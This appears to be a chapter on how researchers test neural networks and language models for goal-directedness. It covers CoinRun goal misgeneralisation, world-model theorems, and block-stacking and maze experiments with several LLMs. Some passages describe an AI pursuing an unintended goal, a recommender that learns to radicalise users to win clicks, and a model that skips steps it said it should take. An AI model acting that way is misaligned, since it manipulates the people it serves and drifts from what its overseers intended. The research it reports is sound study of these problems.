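Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. They usually fix the weights before putting the network to use, and the tests differ on whether the trained network is an agent. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing AlphaGo's policy network by its goal, although it only reacts to the position on the board. Kenton and colleagues think a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it can't adapt once its weights are fixed. They count the training process as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

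If the rules of Go were reversed so that the player with less territory won, a network already trained under the normal rules would keep surrounding territory and lose. A network trained under the reversed rules would learn to give territory away. The causal test therefore finds a goal in the training but not in the trained network.

As long as the rules stay the same, however, "it wants to win" is a very good short description of how the network plays. Orseau and colleagues give the example informally, since nobody can calculate the best move in Go, but a rough calculation illustrates it. Listing the weights of a network with 4 million weights of 16 bits each takes 64 million bits. If a strong player who assumes the network wants to win predicts its moves less exactly than the weights do, and so needs 2 extra bits per move to describe them, the list becomes the shorter description overall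 only after 32 million moves, or 320,000 games of 100 moves each.

Both claims can be true, because they concern different predictions. Treating the network as if it wants to win helps an opponent predict its play under the usual rules, but the network won't adjust to new rules.

Like the thermostat company, a training process may have a different goal from the one that best describes its product. If a network learned Go only by copying strong players' moves, the causal test would label accurate copying as the utility of its training. An opponent would still do best to assume the network wants to win.

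### What exactly is the candidate?

Readers of the paper by Kenton and colleagues have objected to counting a system together with its creation process as the agent. Most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and a network combined with a training run that ended last year is a strange one. "A learned policy" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an abstract rule or a file on a disk, neither of which acts. The robot or running program that follows the policy would be a better candidate. This is a fair point about wording, but it doesn't change the verdict, because a robot that follows a fixed policy still won't adapt if someone swaps the wires to its wheels.

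One of the paper's authors replied with the idea of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably doesn't. The author described these ideas as half-developed.

A more serious objection is that the causal test lets a policy change only between trials, while a person can change one after a single event. Someone cheated once by a friend may stop lending money to anybody, and other people may foresee this and behave accordingly. Here the friend's behaviour, an ordinary variable, affects the person's rule for lending. Kenton and colleagues' diagrams don't allow an arrow from an ordinary variable to a rule, and their algorithm reports an error if it finds one.

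### Adapting with fixed weights

Some networks can change their behaviour in this way while their weights stay fixed. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers from each step to the next as a memory. If developers train it on many different tasks, it can learn to identify the current task and act accordingly.

Suppose a recurrent network steers a mouse in the icy corridor and can always see the cheese. In half of its training sessions, the floor moves the mouse the way the network chose 75 per cent of the time. In the other half, the floor moves it the opposite way 75 per cent of the time. The network can do well by keeping a count, adding 1 whenever the mouse goes the chosen way and subtracting 1 whenever it doesn't. It then heads for the cheese if the count is positive and away from it if the count is negative. The coin counter in the discussion of internal states works the same way.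 On a floor it has not yet tried, a network using this count will choose the better direction 84 per cent of the time after three trials and 95 per cent after nine.

This network adapts to the effects of its choices, so its fixed weights are no reason to deny that it is an agent. Its rule for updating the count never changes, but the same was true of the controller that learned whether its machine heated or cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they write only that a learned policy "in general" won't be an agent.

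A tester could easily miss the adaptation by choosing the wrong timescale. After 20 trials on the normal floor, the count will be about 10. If the tester then reverses the floor, the count falls by an average of one half per trial, so the network takes about 20 more trials to change direction. A tester who stops after ten of these will see no response, and a tester who clears the network's memory after every trial will never see one.

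The network also needs a way to find out about the change. Here it has to observe both its own choice and where the mouse ends up. If its camera shows only where the cheese is at the start of each trial, it can't keep the count. A network without memory can learn about a reversed floor only through further training.

The tester can instead announce the change, as experimenters do with people and users do when they prompt a language model. But a response to one announcement is weak evidence, because even a clockwork mouse could have a lever marked "floor reversed" that makes its wheels turn the other way. The tester would have to announce many different changes, preferably ones the system's makers had not prepared it for.

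### The coin at the end of the level

A 2021 experiment shows why it matters whether we examine the network or its training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The network trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

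The network learned to reach the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system still acts capably under new conditions but seems to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

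At least three utility functions fit the network's behaviour in training, and further changes to the game separate them.

| Change to the game | Wants the coin | Wants to reach the end wall | Wants to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin moved, wall made passable | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Runs through the wall |

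When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the network reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so wanting to go right is the only one of the three goals that fits every result. A score such as MEG, based on the training levels alone, could not have singled out this goal, because all three would lead to the same behaviour on those levels.

The share of coins that the network collects can be misleading, because a player running right will often bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a network trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels when it was moved, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only show that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues allowed for these accidental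 collisions by working out how often a player would hit an invisible coin.

Small changes to training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, then spread the coins evenly over the last 20 per cent of each training level. That network could find coins anywhere in a level. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues found that a simulated mouse trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

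These results come from small networks that each learned a single game. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were asking similar questions about language models, which can receive a new goal in every prompt.

### Two verdicts on the same runner

Langosco and colleagues used the Bayesian test to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the agent mixture predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does. Orseau, who had joined the project, tried the definition on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to where the goal used to be, the negative log-likelihood was 14.1 nats under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, giving odds of about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent.

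They contrasted this with a policy that loses its skill and moves at random for 50 steps unless it comes across the path it has memorised. The device mixture scored 69 nats, lower than the agent mixture's 72, so the test classed this policy as a device. But guessing 50 moves at random scores 69.3 nats, so the device mixture did hardly better than chance. The test separated competent from incompetent movement, which is what Langosco and colleagues needed, but these figures give little evidence about competent devices. The paths also came from simple rules that imitated the trained networks, not from the networks themselves.

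The causal test gives the CoinRun network the opposite verdict. The network has no memory and sees one picture at a time, so if someone swapped the left and right buttons, it would press the same buttons as before and run the wrong way. We can describe it as a device that keeps pressing "right" and jumps over whatever is in front of it, and neither moving the coin nor opening the wall rules out that description.

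The training process does respond to where the coins are, as the levels with randomly placed coins showed. The causal test would label the coin reward as the training process's utility. Someone who examined only the training would expect the network to seek the coin, and would be wrong on levels where the coin had been moved. Watching only the finished network would let them predict its behavior well on new levels, but not how further training would change it.

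The network and its training can also differ in whether something is a means or an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the player needs keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Under the training reward, keys were only a means to opening chests, but the network's behaviour fits a description in which keys are worth collecting for their own sake.

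### How a recommender learns about its users

The same question applies to the recommender discussed under interventions, which affects people. It aims for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, and whether it influences opinions in a goal-directed way depends on where that model came from.

Take a recommender that can show a moderate or an extreme article. Users click on moderate articles half the time, this week and next. They click on extreme ones 40 per cent of the time, but an extreme article this week converts a share s of its readers, who then click on 90 per cent of such articles next week. Over the two weeks, the moderate choice brings an average of 1 click and the extreme choice brings

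0.4 + 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.8 + 0.5s.

The extreme article wins if s is above 0.4.

If the developers train the user model on two-week records of past users, its predictions will reflect these conversions. With s at 0.6, the model predicts 1.1 clicks for the extreme article, so the recommender shows that one. If users had been harder to convert, with s at 0.2, the model would have predicted 0.9 clicks and the recommender would have shown the moderate article. The choice depends on how easily people change their minds, and changing opinions is a means to getting clicks, which is why Kenton and colleagues would call the influence goal-directed.

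If the developers instead use a fixed formula that compares each article with the user's original opinion, the prediction is 1 click for the moderate article and 0.8 for the extreme one, whatever the value of s. The recommender may still change some people's opinions, but only as a side effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary diagram of decisions and utilities can safely be used to infer a system's incentives only if decision rules are the only rules that respond to other rules. The recommender trained on past records does not meet this condition, because its rule for predicting clicks responds to the rule for how opinions change.

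To find this out by experiment, a tester would have to wait for enough new data. If the company retrains its system every month on the last six months of records, and s suddenly drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the records average 0.4 after three months and the two articles tie. The recommender switches only at the fourth retraining. Between retrainings its policy is frozen, so it counts as a device on the strict reading, but users see the same extreme articles whether it is classed as a device or an agent.

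The tester should also check what the records contain. If they covered only the first week, the model would never learn about conversions, and the recommender would show moderate articles throughout.

### What a policy must contain if it copes with change

If a system responds well to many changes, its responses must contain a lot of information about the world. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise with the theorem discussed under interventions, which lets a tester recover an approximate causal model from the choices of a low-regret policy.

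The policy receives a description of each change as an input and has to respond without further training. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Since the policy receives the description as an input, a network with frozen weights could meet the theorem's conditions.

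They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret. The rare exceptions to the original theorem include variables that affect how widely an outcome varies but not its average. The best choice never depends on such a variable, so the policy doesn't have to reflect it.

The clockwork mouse with a lever shows the theorem's limits as a test of agency. If engineers gave it enough levers, each with the best response to a different change, its table of responses would contain the causal model too. The theorem is about what information a policy contains, so it doesn't distinguish a system that works out its responses from one that looks them up.

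### Many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment the same and varied the goal instead. Their agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps in a goal is its depth. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world, that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the chances of moving between states never change.

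Their method uses either-or goals. We can apply it to the mouse on the icy floor by giving the mouse 20 attempts to go right and a choice between two goals, ending up on the right at most r times or more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of them. If the mouse slips a quarter of the time, the chance that it ends up on the right at most 14 times is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most 15 times is 59 per cent. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than r" when r is 14 or less and "at most r" when r is 15 or more. From the switch at 15, a tester can infer without observing any slips that the mouse's attempts to go right work about three quarters of the time.

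Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on all goals up to depth n. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the tester's estimate is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the icy floor, with P = 0.75, this gives the following limits.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
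|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

An agent that is bad at very long tasks can reveal as much as one that is perfect at shorter ones. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.004, four times that probability, so the agent may know nothing about such events.

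An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. To reach the right-hand square in one move, the mouse only has to know that "right" is the better choice, which is true whether choosing it moves the mouse right 55 or 95 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of the agents. The recovered models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their environment, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model.

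Coping with new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed world. Suppose a barometer's needle and the weather always change in the same time step. An agent can plan for any combination of the two if it knows how likely each combination is. But if someone glues the needle in place, the agent must also know that the needle doesn't cause the weather.

### Looking inside the network

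Researchers often look for a world model by training a probe, a small program that reads some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. The 2025 theorem gives them a reason to expect a world model in a sufficiently capable and general agent. The network computes its policy from its internal activity, so any information in the policy must also be in that activity. If a probe finds no model in such an agent, the researchers probably looked in the wrong place or for the wrong form of model.

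Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show where the model is or that the network plans with it. Failing to recover a model from behaviour also doesn't prove that there is none, because a network may have an accurate model of its world but plan badly. A probe might then find the model even though their method didn't.

To check that a network uses what a probe has found, researchers change the internal representation and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting the network to respond sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it has a causal model.

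We can't use either theorem to discover a network's goal, because both start from a known goal or utility function. The CoinRun network has high regret if we assume that its goal is the coin, so the 2024 theorem gives us no reason to expect it to track the coin's position. The network's internal values would also have been a poor guide to its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it as an actor with a critic, and found that the critic's reward estimates were highest beside the end wall and that a visible coin had no detectable effect on them. Anyone who inferred the network's goal from those estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall, but it never stopped when it got there.

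## Language models: experiments on goal-directedness

A tester can tell a language model that its actions have different effects by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "Pressing LEFT now moves you right", and see at once whether its answers change, without retraining it. A tester who swaps the left and right buttons in CoinRun has no way to tell the trained network about the change. But developers also train language models to act on whatever the prompt contains, so a model that changes its answer may be pursuing a goal under new conditions or may only be responding to the wording.

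### Fixing an outcome in words

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tried this kind of intervention on GPT-4. They start from a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, were that action also guaranteed to produce the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

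To test a system whose beliefs we can't examine, they fix an outcome and check whether the system changes its policy, which is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. They prove that their test agrees with their own definition for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting this assumption for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet it.

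In one case, a user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for help and not to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. In another case, the prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. It drops the hint if the user has already mentioned a banana, but not if the user has mentioned an apple. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help in the first case and to say "banana" in the second.

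Ward and colleagues' last case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses if the user adds "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations, in which the added sentence does more than establish that the user can already make C-4. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

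Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of an answer as a change of policy, but the causal test depends on distinguishing a new policy from a new input to the same policy. GPT-4's weights are frozen, so it is a fixed rule from prompts to answers. An extra sentence in the prompt is a new input to that rule, just as a smell from a different direction is a new input to the clockwork mouse. A tester can get closer to measuring a policy by stating the change as a general fact and then asking about many situations. If adding "LEFT moves you right" correctly changes the answers in a hundred different mazes, it is reasonable to treat those answers as a new policy.

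### A control for obedience

The explosives case needs a simple control. The tester could replace "I already know how to make C-4" with "I don't know how to make C-4". Both sentences name the explosive, but only the first fixes the outcome. If GPT-4 refuses both times, the name probably caused the refusal. The apple served as a partial control of this kind in the banana game.

It is harder to distinguish a model that works out the consequences of its moves from one that has just learned to swap left and right whenever it reads that the controls are reversed. One way, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' procedure, is to check whether the model stops swapping when the choice no longer matters. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the prompt asks the model to reach it. In two of the four prompts below, a slope carries the model to the cheese whichever way it goes.

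| Prompt | Model that pursues the cheese | Model that swaps on reading "reversed" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal controls | Right | Right |
| Reversed controls | Left | Left |
| Normal controls, slope | Either way | Right |
| Reversed controls, slope | Either way, as often as with normal controls | Left |

Without the slope, both models give the same answers. With the slope, a model that pursues only the cheese has no reason to choose differently when the controls are reversed. A large difference over many runs would therefore suggest that the wording caused it.

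The tester could also leave out the announcement and let the model make several moves in which LEFT takes it right. If the model then starts pressing LEFT to go right, it has learned the change from the results of its moves.

Even with these controls, the goal itself came from the prompt. For a system that does whatever its user asks, following the instruction may be the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that a score for such a system has to take the instruction into account. Suppose an assistant fetches tea or coffee, as requested, and users ask for each half the time. No preference between the drinks predicts its choices better than chance, so its MEG is 0 if the utility depends only on the drink. If the utility can also depend on the request, "bring what the user asked for" predicts every choice, and the MEG is 0.69 nats.

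According to the same paper, scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because the text consists of the model's own actions, and some contrived goal can always be found to fit them. The tester needs an outcome outside the text, such as which drink arrives. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG only for policies in a small gridworld, and they warn that computing it may be intractable for systems with many variables.

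### Separating effort from ability

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. A score based on success alone can't tell these apart. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

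(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks involve stacking between three and five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so averaging repeated measurements makes the estimate more accurate. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 centimetres high, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 34 per cent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each cuts this to 11 per cent.

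In the cognitive-effort task, the model is given the block heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the plan-and-execute task, it must also build the towers step by step, while the program replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The combined task is the same, except that the model is not given the heights.

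To estimate each model's ability, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tested it on the parts of these tasks separately. For the task of building the tallest tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task. In each, they added similar errors to the blocks' true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The result shows what the model could achieve if it measured blocks as accurately during the full task as it did when measuring was its only task.

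With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the best pair makes one of 17 centimetres. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to reach 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model whose towers were just as high, but which measured only well enough to reach 16.2 centimetres, would score 1.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the margin was too small to be sure. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and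 then continued without taking them.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but when they also had to plan the towers, their scores fell and they did no better than the other models. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues found that longer conversations did not explain this drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its abilities allowed.

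The method assumes that models use more of their ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model underuses its ability on both, the testers underestimate that ability and its score comes out too high. They excluded runs that took too many steps, although a model that drifts from the task without finishing it may be showing the lack of persistence they wanted to measure. Such exclusions were occasional and mostly involved the smaller models.

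A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues accept this because they aim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

The score doesn't distinguish agents from devices either. A fixed program that measured each block nine times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1, because it would measure just as carefully in both settings. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability might deal with odd cases such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can't move. For the stone, the best possible result and the random result are the same, so the formula gives 0/0. An undefined score seems right here, since nothing the stone does could be evidence for or against the craving.

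### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model in more depth in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose internal activity outsiders can read. At each step, the model received a text map of the whole maze and had to choose the next move on a shortest route to a goal square. The 300 mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense layouts without loops.

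All the model's moves lay on a shortest route on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent did in the densest mazes. Averaged over all densities, the share of such moves fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the layouts without making them harder. They reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged its rows and columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, and the measured effects were small. This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply favour one direction. But each move still had the same effect, so a clockwork mouse that follows a smell would pass this test too.

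Other experiments added keys to the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs and in 75.5 per cent of runs without the key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

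Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which describes at length how keys and doors work and stresses that one must pick up the key before opening the door. A model that follows this advice too readily would also collect useless keys. Repeating the experiment with a shorter prompt, or with an equally prominent object unrelated to doors, would help separate the two explanations.

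### Reading the map inside

A model that is still pursuing the goal may make a wrong move because it has a wrong picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to reconstruct that picture from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason in writing. The probes classified each square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor.

The best probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and for 75.7 per cent in mazes 11 squares wide. It nearly always labelled the goal's square correctly, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even in the largest mazes, its best estimates of the goal's position and the model's position were less than two steps off on average, but it identified walls much less reliably.

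Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. They infer that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. On a fairly open floor, two of the four moves often lie on some shortest route, so a random move will fit a map about half the time. Maps from unrelated mazes would provide a fairer comparison.

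Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed maps 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for the real mazes. If the maps were good copies of the picture the model acts on, they should have predicted its moves better than the real mazes did. Arghal and colleagues explain that the reconstruction allows only one square each for the goal and the model, while the model's own representation is blurred. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real mazes did. But some improvement was inevitable, because each extra candidate can only add to the moves that count as right.

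Other probes tested for plans and distances. One predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activity recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activity recorded afterwards. From the earlier activity, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But routes often contain straight stretches, so a probe that predicted the same direction five times might also beat random guessing. The distance probes were off by about three steps.

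The accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned, even as the next move became easier to predict. Anyone who looked for a goal only at that point might conclude that the model had no clear representation of one. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that looking for a representation of the goal can mislead in general, because an animal or program can head for a goal without representing it. They cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracks progress through a task instead of the goal itself.

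To test whether the model uses this map, Arghal and colleagues copied activity into it from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together at suitable points always changed it, but replacing all the activity for the text of the maze is close to showing the model a different maze. The model's behaviour and internal activity are both evidence that it has information about the goal, but the experiments do not show which part of that activity guides its moves.

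Arghal and colleagues also tried partly hidden mazes. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking in its written reasoning. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

### Goals that the prompt doesn't set

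In the maze and block experiments, the testers chose the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept using one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little.

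This consistency suggests that training gives each model its own habits of choice. It doesn't prove that the models have lasting goals, since a device with a fixed habit would also be consistent. A tester could change which choices pay off and see whether the models move away from their usual solution.

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier.

| Study | Language models |
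|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| Xu and Rivera | LLaMA-2-7B |
| Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Arghal and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, with brief trials of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Thinking |
| Molinaro and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur |

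These failures shouldn't be taken as limits of current systems, since newer models may well measure their blocks more carefully or stop revisiting dead ends. By October 2026, GPT-4 was more than three years old, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking was nearly a year old. GPT-OSS-20B was small when it came out, and Arghal and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting because it otherwise failed to finish on hard mazes.

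### Model, persona or whole system

It is also unclear what a prompt-based experiment tests. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model can, in some contexts, simulate an agent with beliefs and goals. If a model plays a chess coach who wants a pupil to win under one prompt and the pupil's rival under another, both characters will pass a test for goal-directedness but with opposite goals, so each result concerns the model together with its prompt.

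To learn about the model itself, a tester has to vary the character it plays and see what stays the same. GPT-4's interest in the word "banana" came from one line of the prompt and would presumably disappear without it. No line of the prompt told it to send the heart patient for help, so that tendency more likely came from training. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues found similar rankings across several tasks, which is some evidence for a trait of the model, but the tasks all involved blocks and used similar prompts.

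Companies often add software to a model, such as tools, stored notes and a loop that feeds the results of each action back to the model. This software can change the result of a test for agency. Suppose someone tells an AI office assistant on Monday that the second-floor printer now prints in colour. If the software saves a note, the assistant will send colour documents there on Tuesday. Without the note, the same model will send them to the old printer, so only the whole system adapts.

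*Just Do It!?* (2025) evaluates whole systems of this kind, which operate a computer for their users. A language model judges each system from its reasoning, its actions and a description of what was on the screen. The judge decides whether the system showed an undesirable tendency that the paper calls blind goal-directedness, and separately whether the system carried out what it intended. The paper tested different inputs for the judge and used those that produced the closest agreement with human evaluations. However, the judge's instructions already describe the patterns to look for, so it starts from the assumption that there is an agent to interpret, as did the people who watched Baker and colleagues' aliens.
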